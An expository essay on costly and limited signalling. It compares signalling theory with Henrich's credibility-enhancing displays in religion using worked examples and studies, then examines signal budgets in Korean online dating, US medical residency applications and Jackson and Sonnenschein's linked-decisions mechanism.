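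Signals can also be partly honest. When faking has a small cost, models allow a mixed state in which some senders who lack the trait signal anyway and readers respond only some of the time. In the chick example, with one in ten hungry, a parental loss of 0.1 and a begging cost of 0.03, the cost is too low to keep all the well-fed chicks quiet. There is a stable state in which every hungry chick begs, 44% of the well-fed ones beg too, and the parent answers 60% of the begging. One begging chick in five is then hungry, which is twice the rate in the nest as a whole, and no begging chick gains by falling silent.

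## Costly religious practice as proof of sincere belief

People in many societies fast, pierce their skin, walk on hot coals or burn food they could have eaten, because they think a god or an ancestor wants it. Researchers have two main explanations of why these practices last even though they use up time, health and money. In signalling theory, the sacrifice identifies the people who want to belong to the group for a long time. In Joseph Henrich's theory of credibility-enhancing displays (CREDs), the sacrifice convinces onlookers that the person making it really believes what he professes, and some of them then come to believe it too.

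### A flat price for joining

The economist Laurence Iannaccone, in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), treated religion as a club good, something that members produce together and only members enjoy. Each half-hearted member makes worship and mutual aid worse for the rest, and leaders can't easily tell who is half-hearted. Iannaccone showed that rational members may gain from odd clothes, food bans and other sacrifices that produce nothing.

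Suppose that a congregation attracts two kinds of people in equal numbers. Stayers remain for ten years and help other members, which costs each stayer 1 a year. Drifters stay for one year and help nobody, and then new drifters replace them. Every member receives help worth 4 a year multiplied by the share of members who are stayers. Since half the members are stayers, each stayer receives 2 and spends 1 a year, for a net gain of 10 over ten years.

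Suppose the congregation now requires an unpleasant initiation that imposes a burden of 5 on anyone who joins. A drifter could gain at most 4 in his one year, so he does not join. A stayer now gains 3 a year, or 30 in all, which leaves 25 after the initiation. Any burden above 4 and up to 30 would keep the drifters out and the stayers in, although above 20 the stayers would be better off accepting the drifters.

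The initiation hurts both kinds of people equally, and it separates them only because membership is worth more to one kind (differential benefit). The anthropologist Richard Sosis and others have applied this reasoning to ritual in general. An onlooker learns from the initiation how much the newcomer expects to gain from belonging, which may have little to do with theology.

Sacrifice can also raise contributions without revealing anything about the people who make it. If a group bans dancing and drink, its members have less to do in the evenings and may spend more of them at church. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues created similar conditions in a laboratory experiment. Their subjects divided money between a private account and a group account, and the experimenters multiplied whatever went to the group. The subjects could also choose which group to enter, and in the "high sacrifice" groups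 a dollar in the private account was worth less. Free-riders tended to avoid those groups, and the people who entered had less reason to keep money for themselves.

The second effect can be strong enough to change what a selfish person does. Suppose each dollar contributed to a group of four is doubled and split equally, so the contributor gets 50 cents back. A selfish member contributes nothing when a dollar he keeps is worth a full dollar to him, but he contributes everything if the group's rules reduce that value to 40 cents. Generous giving in a strict sect therefore doesn't show that its members care more than other people, since they may only have fewer other uses for their money.

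### Henrich's argument

Henrich's *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion* starts from the observation that people learn much of what they know by copying others, especially the successful and prestigious. Before language, misleading a learner hurt the deceiver, because someone who wanted to pass off bad food as good had to eat it himself. Once people could talk, a man who thought that blue mushrooms would make him ill could praise them without eating any. A leader could announce that the ancestors spoke through him and wanted every house to give him a pig.

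Henrich proposes that natural selection gave learners a defence against people who profess beliefs they do not hold. Learners give more weight to a professed belief when the speaker also does something that would seem costly to him if he did not hold it. Henrich first called such acts inferentially potent displays, and later credibility-enhancing displays (CREDs). A CRED has to be something that an insincere person would probably avoid, but it need not be a sacrifice for a sincere one. For example, someone who says that blue mushrooms are safe to eat can eat some himself, which will not harm him if he is right.

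He supports the idea with older experiments on children. In one, a woman visited children aged 14 to 48 months at home, played with them until they were comfortable, and then put out an unfamiliar food with the words "something to eat". A quarter of the children tried it, compared with three quarters when she ate some as she spoke. In a larger set of experiments, children aged 5 to 11 watched someone play a miniature bowling game and then played alone, beside a charity jar where they could donate their winnings. They gave more if the earlier player had given and less if he had kept everything. Telling them they should give had little or no effect unless the speaker gave too.

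The charity experiments are good evidence that the children learned something and were not just performing, because it made little difference whether the player stayed in the room, and the effect was still there months later. The experiments are weaker evidence for the inference Henrich has in mind, because a child who copies what adults do and ignores what they say would behave the same way without considering what the adult believed.

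Even if learners infer sincere belief from a costly religious act, the act reflects both belief and desire. A pilgrim who gives up 100 for a place in paradise shows only that his confidence in paradise, multiplied by its value to him, is at least 100. He may be 90% sure of something he values at 112, or 10% sure of something he values at 1,000. An onlooker can't work out how strongly he wants paradise without already knowing how firmly he believes in it.

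### How a belief and a practice keep each other going

The next step is a mathematical model of a whole population. Let *φ* be the share of people who hold a belief, such as that God is watching, and *q* the share who follow a costly practice, such as attending long services. People meet at random and may copy each other, and they are more likely to copy someone who seems successful. The practice makes a person less successful by *c*. To a believer it also has an attraction *b*, because the belief gives a reason for it. In each round the practice changes in proportion to

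*q*(1 − *q*)(*bφ* − *c*),

so it spreads when *φ* is greater than *c*/*b*. With few believers about, most people see only the cost.

The belief itself neither helps nor harms anyone. Learners distrust all professed beliefs to some degree, but they give extra credit *ψ* to a believer who follows the practice and a smaller extra credit *δ* to an unbeliever who abstains from it. Rearranged slightly, Henrich's equation makes the change in the belief proportional to

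*φ*(1 − *φ*)[*ψ*(1 − *c*)*q* − *δ*(1 − *q*)].

The belief spreads when *q* is greater than 1/(1 + (1 − *c*)*ψ*/*δ*). The factor 1 − *c* is there because people who follow the practice look a little less successful and so attract fewer imitators. The general distrust cancels out because it counts equally against both sides.

When *c* = 0.2, *b* = 0.5, *ψ* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.1, the practice spreads once more than 40% of people believe, and the belief spreads once more than about 29% of people practise. If both shares start above these levels, they rise until everybody believes and practises. If both start below, they fall to zero. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on which share moves faster. The practice always dies out when *b* is no greater than *c*, and it cannot persist stably when learners give no extra credit to actions.

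A population can settle into a practice that makes all of its members worse off. Henrich thinks that competition between groups explains why so many lasting practices go with beliefs that favour cooperation. A group whose costly rituals sustain the belief that God rewards those who defend his people may outlast or absorb a group whose rituals sustain no useful belief, and unsuccessful groups may copy successful ones. He gives the example of Irakia, a village in New Guinea whose senior men decided in 1971 to adopt the pig-raising customs of their more successful neighbours, the Fore. The villagers were to sing, dance and play flutes for their pigs, and also to plant more sweet potatoes. Pig production rose at first. The case shows people copying a more successful group's rituals, but the extra sweet potatoes alone could have caused the rise.

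### Two onlookers at a church collection

The two theories are easy to confuse because both begin with one person giving something up while another watches. Suppose a woman puts 20 in the church collection plate in front of her neighbours and her young nephew.

In a signalling account, the neighbours conclude that she means to stay in the congregation, so they lend her their van and trust her with their spare key. She gains from their goodwill, and they gain from having chosen someone reliable to help. The neighbours learn about her, but nobody's convictions change. Their conclusion is well founded because a visitor who planned to leave within the month would not have thought their goodwill worth 20.

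The nephew learns something else from his aunt's gift. He decides that she must really think God rewards giving, and this makes him more inclined to think so himself. Once he does, giving looks worthwhile, and he starts to give too. The aunt need not gain anything from his conversion, and if God does not reward giving, both of them are just poorer. The cost also need not deter anyone. In a parish where every adult believes, there are no sceptics to deter, but the nephew can still be persuaded as long as he thinks a sceptic would have kept the 20.

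Sincere belief matters less to neighbours judging someone's commitment to the congregation than to a young relative deciding whether to adopt the belief. Giving to the collection could distinguish long-term members from visitors even if everyone there were secretly an atheist who valued the company. Credibility-enhancing displays (CREDs) depend on the content of the belief, because the belief has to give people a reason for the practice.

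The two accounts also differ on whether trust can change. A signalling model allows the neighbours to stop trusting people who give, as they would do better to if visitors began to pay and then vanish with the van. In Henrich's model, learners give actions a fixed weight. That habit would have served people well in learning which mushrooms are safe to eat, where mistakes soon show, but it may carry over to claims about heaven, which nobody can check.

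Signalling and credibility-enhancing displays (CREDs) can both occur in the same church at the same service, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. To support signalling, a researcher would have to show that onlookers treat people who perform the practice better, that those people really are better partners, and that the practice would not have been worthwhile for the others. To support CREDs, she would have to show that seeing the practice changes what people believe.

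### Communes and kibbutzim

Sosis compared 200 nineteenth-century American communes in *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000). Twenty years after their founding, 39% of the religious communes were still going, against 6% of the secular ones. To find out why, he and Eric Bressler counted the costly requirements, such as limits on food, sex, possessions and marriage, in the 83 communes whose rules they could reconstruct (*Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, 2003). Religious communes imposed more than twice as many requirements as secular ones, and the religious communes with more requirements lasted longer. Among secular communes, the number of requirements made no clear difference.

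Sosis and Bressler took the result as support for signalling, while Henrich took it as support for his own theory. He objected that signalling models do not describe how institutions change over decades, or explain why commune members and leaders thought the requirements had strengthened commitment. He also argued that the models do not explain why a sacrifice should be harder for an unbeliever than for a believer, or why communes did not keep inventing more sacrifices to get more benefits.

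The last two objections are weak. The cost need not differ between people, as the congregation's flat initiation shows, and once an initiation keeps out every drifter, a harsher one adds no benefit. The point about commitment is stronger, because screening applicants does not change the people who are admitted.

The secular communes are hard to explain if costly requirements work only by screening out uncommitted members. If giving up meat keeps out drifters, it should do so whether or not the commune is religious. Henrich's explanation is that religious beliefs need more support from displays because they are harder to accept, and last longer once people hold them because events seldom refute them. But the secular communes had fewer requirements, so an effect among them would have been harder to detect. The study design also cannot show whether the requirements or the longevity came first.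 A commune that survived for fifty years had more time to add rules than one that closed after two, and a founder with devoted followers could impose more rules from the start.

Experiments can measure cooperation more directly. For *Religious Ritual and Cooperation* (2003), Sosis and Bradley Ruffle anonymously paired members of religious and secular kibbutzim (collective settlements in Israel) in a game played once for real money. Money left in a common pot grew by half and was then split equally between the two players, so each shekel returned only 0.75 to the player who left it. In the religious kibbutzim, the more often men attended public prayer, the more money they left. Only men there take part in the public rituals, but a general difference between the sexes does not explain the result, because the researchers found no such difference in the secular kibbutzim. They also controlled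 for what each player expected the other to do.

This is some of the best evidence that frequent worshippers really are more cooperative, as signalling theory requires. It is also compatible with CREDs. Cooperative men may choose to attend more, or attending may make men more cooperative, and a single round of the game would give the same result either way.

A study from Mauritius gives some support to the idea that rituals change people. Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues, in *Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (2013), paid people 200 rupees at a Hindu festival and let them give some of it anonymously to a temple. After a session of collective prayer, people gave about 80 rupees on average. After a procession in which devotees pierced their bodies and dragged heavy carts, the devotees gave about 130 and those who had only walked beside them gave about 160. Those who only walked had not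 gone through the pain, so it can't have screened them for generosity. But the researchers did not assign people to the two events, so more generous people may have chosen to walk in the procession.

Martin Lang and colleagues tested costly signals without religion in *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action* (2022). In their study, 372 Czech students chose between a group whose members wasted some of their money to signal that they would contribute and a group without that requirement. Cooperative students sorted themselves into the wasteful group more effectively when the waste was large, and they contributed more of what they had left. But the students who earned the most were in the group with the small waste. A flat cost can therefore sort people without any shared belief, although, as in Spence's job market, the sorting may cost more than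 it brings in.

### Reputations in India and Indonesia

Eleanor Power lived in two villages in Tamil Nadu, South India, where some people worship daily and some fulfil vows to a goddess by walking on coals or having their skin pierced. For *Discerning devotion* (2017), she recorded residents' religious practices and asked them which of their neighbours had various good qualities. Villagers who did more, and at greater cost, had a reputation for devotion, generosity and other traits of a good neighbour. In *Social support networks and religiosity in rural South India* (2017), she mapped who turned to whom for help, such as a loan or advice, and found that the same people were more likely to have supportive ties.

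These are real reputations and relationships among people who have known each other for years, which few laboratory studies can offer. The findings support signalling theory's account of how onlookers respond, but they do not show that the onlookers are right, because people can have a reputation for generosity without being generous. The supportive relationships may also come before the vow, since someone with many friends has people to look after her children while she prepares for it. Power did not set out to measure whether watching a firewalk strengthened anyone's faith, so her results provide little evidence about CREDs.

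For *Why do religious leaders observe costly prohibitions?* (2020), Manvir Singh and Henrich asked Mentawai villagers on Siberut Island, Indonesia, about their shamans, who must at times abstain from sex and certain foods. The villagers regarded shamans who kept such prohibitions as more sincere in their beliefs, as CREDs theory predicts, and as more cooperative, as Singh and Henrich expected from signalling theory.

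The villagers drew both conclusions, which fits the view that one act can serve both purposes but means the study can't choose between the theories. A different answer about cooperation wouldn't have refuted signalling either, because people can favour the right partners without being able to say why, just as a peahen can choose a healthy mate without any opinion about his health. Singh and Henrich also asked how costly the prohibitions seemed in general, but testing signalling requires knowing whether they would cost an insincere shaman more than a sincere one, or benefit him less.

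### What people remember of their parents

If CREDs spread belief, people who saw more of them as children should be more religious as adults. Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester tested this in *Religious actions speak louder than words* (2017) with two surveys of Americans. They asked respondents how much their caregivers had done things such as attending services, making personal sacrifices for their religion and acting as good religious role models. Respondents who reported more of this behavior were more likely to believe in God and tended to be more certain of that belief, even after the researchers allowed for how much religious teaching they remembered.

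Aiyana Willard and Lubomír Cingl compared two countries in *Testing theories of secularization and religious belief in the Czech Republic and Slovakia* (2017). The two were one state for most of the twentieth century, but Czechs are among the least religious people in Europe and Slovaks are much more religious. Childhood exposure to credibility-enhancing displays (CREDs) explained more of this gap than differences in how secure people felt. Will Gervais, Maxine Najle and Nava Caluori reported a similar result for 1,417 Americans in *The Origins of Religious Disbelief* (2021). Of the factors they compared, a lack of CREDs in childhood was the strongest predictor of disbelief.

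Signalling theory does not predict this pattern, because costly signals distinguish believers from unbelievers without changing what anyone believes, but several ordinary explanations fit it. Atheists may remember their parents as less devout than they were. Parents who sacrifice for their religion also tend to live among believers and choose religious friends and schools, and surveys can only partly control for these influences. The survey questions are also too broad to isolate the effect of acts that an unbeliever would have avoided, since a parent can be a good role model or attend church every week with almost no sacrifice.

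The most convincing test concerns solar panels. Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues, in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018), studied a programme in 58 Connecticut towns in which volunteers encouraged their neighbours to install panels. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more households than those who had not. Because the keenest volunteers may have been both more likely to install panels and better at persuading, the researchers also ran experiments that varied whether an imagined volunteer had installed them. People were more willing to follow a volunteer who had, apparently because they thought the volunteer believed in the panels. No group was choosing its members, so the experiments isolate persuasion from screening. They do not show that acting on a belief is as persuasive when nobody can check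 whether the belief is true.

### The infiltrator who pays

Some people have ulterior motives for joining a group and will accept the same costs as an honest recruit. Suppose a swindler expects to take 12 from the congregation. An initiation that costs 5 will not stop him, but one that costs 13 will, and it leaves the stayers with 17, still more than the 10 they had among the drifters. But if a police informer values getting in at 40, no initiation can exclude him without also excluding the stayers, who give up at 30.

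A defender of signalling can answer that informers are rare. If one applicant in a hundred is an informer and the rest are half stayers and half drifters, an initiation that costs 5 raises the share of stayers among those admitted from about 50% to 98% by keeping out the drifters. That is good enough for a congregation that wants help with its roof, but not for a terrorist cell, which a single informer can destroy. The value of the test therefore depends on how much harm a rare fake can do, and outsiders have most reason to infiltrate the groups that one fake could ruin.

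Another answer is a penalty that falls only on people who leave. David Skarbek discusses the tattoos of American prison gangs in *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014). A gang tattoo does little harm to a loyal member, but it can get him killed if he tries to join a rival gang. Such a mark deters an infiltrator who would have to live among the gang's enemies afterwards, but not one whose employers will give him a new name in another state.

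The same objection applies to CREDs, where the infiltrator is an insincere preacher. A man who speaks for the ancestors in a village of fifty houses might publicly sacrifice five of his own pigs and, if the villagers then believe him, collect fifty from them. Learners who reason that no fraud would kill five pigs overlook what he gains from their belief or, in the terms used earlier for the strategic reader, fail to subtract *r*.

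Evidence suggests that people do discount, at least roughly, for what a speaker stands to gain. Henrich describes an experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues in which subjects read newspaper articles that quoted either a famous prosecutor or a criminal on how the justice system should change. Each speaker persuaded readers less when the change would benefit him. A criminal who argued against his own interest was more persuasive than a prosecutor who argued in favor of his own.

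This may help explain why religious leaders so often give up sex, rich food and property. A preacher who gives away five pigs can hope to get more than that back from his followers. One who visibly lives without meat or money has given up much of what a fraud would want from followers, so his self-denial raises the cost of the display and lowers *r*. It does not eliminate *r*, because he can still enjoy power and admiration, and he may break his vows in private. A martyr can collect even less, although he may die for his family's honour rather than for the creed.

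### Commitment after the payment

An initiate's sacrifice of 5 shows what she expected from membership on the day she joined. It gives her no further reason to stay, because the 5 is gone whether she stays or leaves. If she gets 3 a year from the congregation and a new friend offers her a life outside it worth 3.5, she will do better to leave. Her initiation was honest, but anyone who relied on it to predict her next ten years would be wrong.

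One reply is that some sacrifices change what a person can do later, as Iannaccone's stigma partly does. If strange clothes and a missing education make life outside worth only 2.5 to a member, she will stay. But her staying no longer shows that she wants to be there, because she might leave if leaving were easier. Later loyalty reveals less about people's preferences when a sacrifice binds them more firmly.

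Going through an ordeal can also make people value the group more. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had some women read embarrassing words aloud before they could join a discussion group, while others had an easy initiation or none. All of them then heard the same dull discussion, and those who had gone through the severe initiation rated it most highly. The women were assigned to the initiations at random, so how much they had wanted to join is unlikely to explain the result. If religious ordeals have the same effect, they may create some of the devotion that onlookers assume was already there. That may not matter to a group that wants loyal members, but an observer who treats the ordeal as evidence of earlier devotion would overestimate how strong that devotion was.

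Groups can also impose repeated costs, such as weekly services and yearly fasts. These keep the evidence recent, because a member whose interest has faded can stop. But they are worse than an initiation at keeping out drifters. If the congregation replaced its single cost of 5 with 0.5 a year for ten years, stayers would bear the same total cost, but a drifter would bear only 0.5 for a year of help worth up to 4. A group that wants to test both whether newcomers expect to stay and whether members still want to has reason to demand a large cost at the start and small ones afterwards.

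Neither kind of sacrifice by a parent commits a child. The founders of a commune may have given up their property to join, but their children grew up there without choosing to, and the founders' sacrifice is not evidence of what the children believe. The group still depends on what its children come to believe, which is the part of the problem that credibility-enhancing displays (CREDs) address. According to Henrich, only the Hutterites still prosper among the communes that Sosis and Bressler studied. They baptise people as adults, so each generation has to ask to join instead of inheriting membership.

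## Limited signals of interest in dating and medical hiring

Initiates and worshippers signal by giving up money or pleasures, or by enduring pain. A signal that is free to send can also be informative if each sender has only a few, because a signal sent to one recipient can't be sent to another. Sending one therefore has what economists call an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. A Korean dating company has tried signals of this kind, and most American medical specialties now use them to help hospitals decide whom to interview.

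### What a free signal costs

An applicant might value a job at hospital A at 9, at B at 7 and at C at 2. If a note of special interest raises her chance of getting any of these jobs by 10 percentage points, a note is worth 0.9 to her at A, 0.7 at B and 0.2 at C. If she can send as many notes as she likes, she sends three, and each hospital learns only that she would rather have its job than not. If she can send only one, she sends it to A and gives up the 0.7 she would have gained from a note to B. Hospital A then learns that she prefers it to the other two.

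What she gives up by sending a note depends on her alternatives. With two notes, sending one to B means giving up only the 0.2 she could have had at C, and with three notes she gives up nothing. The limit works however easy the notes are to write, so it can survive a change like the arrival of software that writes cover letters, which ruined them as a sign of interest. It also wastes less than education does in Spence's job market, since nobody has to spend years in a classroom to be believed.

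### Virtual roses

Lee and Niederle (2014), in *Propose with a rose?*, tested limited signals at two online dating events in South Korea in the summer of 2008. None of the 613 participants had ever married, almost all were college graduates, and most were around thirty. For five days, each could send a ready-made proposal for a date to up to ten people, and could attach a virtual rose to a proposal to show special interest. They then had four days to decide which proposals to accept. The company gave eight roses to a randomly chosen fifth of the participants and two to the rest.

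Participants accepted 295 of the 1,921 proposals. A rose raised the chance of acceptance by 3.3 percentage points, a relative increase of about a fifth, once the researchers adjusted for differences between recipients and for the sender's age, location and desirability. Without those adjustments, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. The researchers measured desirability with the company's index, which was based on income, looks, education and family and was hidden from members.

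The random allocation gives stronger evidence that the roses made the difference. Women with eight roses got an average of 0.70 dates from their own proposals, against 0.38 for women with two. Among men in greater Seoul with fully verified profiles, the figures were 0.83 and 0.56. Lee and Niederle also used the allocation to estimate the effect of a single rose at 4.1 points, which is close to the first estimate but too imprecise to rule out zero.

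The effect depended on how desirable the sender and recipient were. Roses made no measurable difference to the most desirable 30% of recipients, who presumably took it for granted that people wanted to meet them. In the middle group, a rose raised acceptance by 7.8 percentage points, from a base of about 18%. Roses helped most when the sender ranked above the recipient. A rose from someone in the top group added 12.4 points with a recipient in the middle group and 16 with one in the bottom group, although the second figure rests on few proposals. This makes sense if people doubt that someone so desirable is serious about them and a rose reassures them. It does not explain why roses from the bottom group also worked well on the middle group, which had no reason to doubt that the interest was real.

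Roses might have worked only by drawing attention to one proposal among many. To test this, Lee and Niederle compared top and middle recipients who had received similar numbers of proposals and roses. The middle group still responded to roses and the top group did not, which would be surprising if roses worked only by attracting attention.

The experiment shows that recipients treated the roses as credible, but it did not measure whether senders preferred the people they gave them to. The way participants used the roses suggests that many did. About a third of the proposals to the top group carried a rose, although roses had no effect there. Participants trying to get as many dates as possible would have sent those roses elsewhere, so these senders may have been giving them to the people they liked best. In addition, 69% of the women and 32% of the men sent proposals without a rose while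 they still had roses left. The participants were new to the system, and people with more practice might have used it more strategically and less honestly.

### Gold and silver signals

After medical school, American doctors train in a hospital's residency programme, and many then take a fellowship in a narrower field. Most apply through a service run by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). Doctors have been applying to more and more programmes, and directors can't tell which applicants are seriously interested. Ear, nose and throat surgery first let applicants send a limited number of signals of interest in the 2021 season, and 93% of the specialties that use the service had adopted signals by 2025.

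The number of signals varies by specialty. For the 2027 season, applicants have five signals in family medicine and 30 in orthopaedic surgery, according to the AAMC's *Program Signaling for the 2027 MyERAS® Application Season*. Some specialties have two tiers. In anesthesiology, each applicant has five gold signals, which the specialty's programme directors' association, AACPD, defines as "highest interest", and ten silver ones for "very high interest".

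The rates below for the 2026 season come from the AAMC's *2026 Analysis Residency* (2026) and *2026 Analysis Fellowship* (2026). Each rate is the share of applicants whom the median programme interviewed. Osteopathic schools are a separate branch of American medical education. International graduates are those who trained at medical schools abroad.

| Specialty and applicants | Gold | Silver | No signal |
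|---|---|---|---|
| Anesthesiology, MD | 67% | 43% | 1% |
| Anesthesiology, osteopathic | 59% | 25% | 0% |
| Anesthesiology, international | 15% | 3% | 0% |
| Gastroenterology, MD | 63% | 36% | 4% |
| Gastroenterology, osteopathic | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| Gastroenterology, international | 33% | 9% | 1% |

The AAMC warns that these comparisons do not control for everything programmes consider, and that some programmes had few osteopathic or international applicants. People probably send gold signals where they think they fit, and a programme might have interviewed many of these applicants anyway, so the gold signal did not cause the whole gap between 1% and 67% for MD applicants in anesthesiology. The gap also depends on how scarce interviews are. In neonatal medicine, the median programme interviewed every MD applicant who sent a signal of either colour and 86% of those who sent none.

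Programmes also seem to check a signal against other evidence of what the applicant wants. Applicants can name up to three regions where they would like to train. The AAMC's *Exploring the Relationship Between Signaling, Geographic Preferences, & Interview Invitations* (2026) covers a smaller set of programmes. In its data, the median anesthesiology programme interviewed 59% of applicants who sent it a gold signal and had named its region, but only 26% of those who sent gold and had named other regions. Both groups had used one of their five gold signals. This comparison is uncontrolled too, and local applicants may have had other advantages.

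### Allowing for the quality of applicants

Rosenblatt, LaFemina, Sood and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Preference Signals on Interview Selection Across Multiple Residency Specialties and Programs*, controlled for one measure of quality, the score in a national licensing exam. They studied the 2022 season, when applicants had three signals in dermatology and five in internal medicine and general surgery. In all three specialties, signals raised the chance of an interview at a given exam score, and they helped applicants with higher scores more. Programmes varied widely, with predicted chances of an interview ranging from 5% to 80% in dermatology.

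An exam score doesn't capture references, research and other things directors can see, so part of the estimated effect may still reflect better applicants. The estimate was also biased in the other direction, because the organisers had told applicants not to signal their home programme or anywhere they had done a visiting rotation. The applicants who sent a programme no signal therefore included some of the people it knew best, which would make signals look less useful than they were.

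*The Relative Influence of Program Signaling, Geographic Preferences, and In-State Status* (Romanoski, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) covers nine specialties in the 2023 season. It reports that signalling multiplied the odds of an interview at the median programme by between 2.71 (surgery) and 9.07 (anesthesiology). Odds differ from chances, although the paper's summary describes them as if they were the same. An applicant with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by 9.07 gives a chance of about 50%, which is five times as high. The paper describes no control for grades or scores. It also leaves out programmes that interviewed only people who had signalled, which probably lowers the estimates, and programmes where its predictors did no better than chance, which probably raises them.

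Neither study provides as convincing evidence of causation as the experiment in which roses were randomly allocated. But together with the interview rates, they make it very likely that directors respond to signals, and the first study shows that some respond far more than others.

### Why the favourite may get no signal

Those differences matter to an applicant deciding where to send his signals. Suppose he has two signals and is applying to three programmes, where an interview would be worth 10, 8 and 6 to him.

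| Worth of an interview | Chance without a signal | Chance with a signal | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 8 | 10% | 50% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 20% | 60% | 2.4 |

The applicant's expected gain from a signal is the increase in his chance of an interview multiplied by the interview's value to him. He gains most, a total of 5.6, by signalling his second and third programmes and not his favourite. Moving the third programme's signal to his favourite would be better only if he valued an interview there at more than 48.

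The limit on signals still restricts how much he can exaggerate his interest. With unlimited signals he would have told all three programmes that he was especially keen, and now he has to leave one out. But he leaves out his favourite, so its director would be wrong to take his silence for indifference. The director of his third choice does get a signal, and she would be wrong to conclude that her programme is among his top two. Each director sees a decision that depends on both how much he wants the place and how much he thinks a signal will help there. If a signal added 40 points everywhere, the gains would be 4, 3.2 and 2.4, and he would signal the two programmes he liked best.

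The American Economic Association gives each new economist on the job market two signals. In advice that Lee and Niederle quote, it says that the signals "should not be thought of as indicating your top two choices", and that candidates should instead pick departments that would interview them only if they sent a signal. A department that has read this advice knows that its signals come from people who like it well enough and think they have a chance, but may not rank it first. Not everyone follows the advice. In a 2008 survey of candidates, a quarter of the signals from people trained at universities ranked below 150th went to the top 50.

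The AAMC advises medical applicants to signal the programmes that interest them most. If the applicant in the example followed this advice and signalled his first two choices, his total gain would be 3.7, a third less than he could get. The association of directors in lung and intensive-care medicine, APCCMPD (2026), reports that most advisers suggest a mixture of ambitious, likely and safe choices. It adds that a signal may have less effect at highly competitive programmes that receive many signals.

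Applicants give both sincere and strategic reasons for where they send signals. The AAMC's *Program Signals*, a guide for the 2026 season, lists the main influences from the year before as geographic preference, career alignment, closeness to family, perceived likelihood of an interview, and fit. Likelihood of an interview is a strategic reason, while the other four are mostly about what the applicant wants. The guide doesn't give the share of applicants who named each reason, so it can't show how often strategy outweighed preference. Applicants may also be reluctant to tell the AAMC, which runs the system, that they didn't signal their favourite.

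The strategic value of a signal depends on how much it raises the chance of an interview and how much the applicant values the programme, not just on how likely the interview is. If the applicant in the example had only one signal and went by his chance of an interview, he would choose the third programme, where that chance is highest at 60%. He would gain more by choosing the second, because the signal raises his chance by the same amount there and he values an interview there more.

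### What a budget can and cannot compare

If a signal works equally well everywhere, a budget of signals shows which programmes a person wants more than others, but not how much he wants them compared with someone else. A second applicant with the same chances might value the three interviews at 100, 80 and 60. Her gains are ten times as large as his (5, 32 and 24) but come in the same order, so she sends the same signals, and a director who hears from both of them can't tell that she cares ten times as much.

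An auction could show that one person's wants are stronger overall than another's, but it would also favour whoever had more money. Giving everyone the same number of signals removes that advantage, but it also prevents people from showing that their wants are stronger overall. Some of the signals may also have required little sacrifice. An applicant with fifteen signals who would seriously consider only twelve programmes gives up nothing by sending the twelfth, whereas someone who likes forty has to leave 25 without a signal.

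The signals also record what applicants wanted before their interviews. APCCMPD advises programme directors not to use them when ranking candidates after interviews, because applicants may have changed their minds by then. About 18% of the programmes that answered its survey nevertheless used gold signals for ranking.

### Linking many decisions

In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) showed that a budget can make people almost entirely truthful about relative strength when they face many similar decisions. In their simplest example, two people choose between options *a* and *b*. Each favours one option with a strength of 1 or 2, and all four possibilities are equally likely. They would like a rule that picks the option with the larger total strength and tosses a coin if the totals are equal.

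The rule fails when there is only one decision. If the other person is honest, someone who mildly favours *b* gets it with probability 5/8 by saying so and 7/8 by claiming to favour it strongly. Everyone therefore reports a strength of 2, and the rule turns into an ordinary vote. People who rate an AI model's answers can have a similar reason to exaggerate.

Now suppose they face 100 such decisions at once, and each person must report a strong preference for *b* on exactly 25, a mild preference for *b* on 25, and the same for *a*. Suppose one person favours *b* strongly on one question and mildly on another, and has one strong report left. Using it on either question raises his chance of getting his way by 1/4. That increase is worth 0.5 to him on the first question and 0.25 on the second, so he uses it on the first and reports both preferences truthfully.

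This depends on a strong report having the same effect wherever he uses it. Jackson and Sonnenschein ensure this by applying the same rule to every question and assuming he has no idea where the other person will oppose him. If he knew she agreed with him on the question he cared about most, he would win it with a mild report and save the strong one for a question where he needed it. He would then be like the applicant who sends no signal to his favourite programme.

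The general theorem applies to any number of people and any rule that is efficient in advance, meaning that no other rule would make someone better off on average without making someone else worse off. As the number of linked decisions grows, the results approach those the rule would produce if everyone were honest. This requires no payments and no comparison of one person's satisfaction with another's.

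Some reports will still be false, because the budget forces people to lie when their real preferences don't match it. With 100 questions, a person would be expected to feel strongly about 50, but by chance he might feel strongly about 55 and have to understate five. With 10,000 questions, equally bad luck would mean about 50 too many, which is 0.5% of the total instead of 5%. The share of forced lies shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of decisions. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later found that the original limit on the number of lies was too strict, but that the share still approaches zero and the theorem holds with a looser limit (*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*).

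Asking more questions does not help if the budget is wrong for the person. With a budget of 50 strong answers in every 100, someone who feels strongly about 80 questions has to understate 30 of them, and someone who feels strongly about 20 has to exaggerate on 30. The rule then treats the two as equally intense because it is built on that assumption. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) mentions recent work by Ball and Kattwinkel that puts an upper limit on the damage from wrong quotas. The paper also studies someone who delegates several decisions to a better-informed agent without knowing how the circumstances of one are related to those of another, and finds that linking the decisions then brings no benefit.

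### When signals become numerous

In Jackson and Sonnenschein's scheme, the number of decisions grows while the share of strong reports stays at half. Medical specialties have instead increased the number of signals without adding programmes, which changes what a signal means.

Suppose an applicant values 20 programmes at 20, 19, 18 and so on down to 1, and a signal is equally effective at all of them. If she has three signals, a director who receives one knows that she values the programme at 18 or more, while a director who receives none knows only that she values it at 17 or less. With 15 signals, those values fall to 6 or more and 5 or less. As signals become more common, directors learn less from receiving one and more from not receiving one. Lee and Niederle suggest that this may be why participants who had eight roses themselves responded to roses about as much as the others did. To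 them, a proposal without a rose may have looked like one of the two in ten that the sender cared about least.

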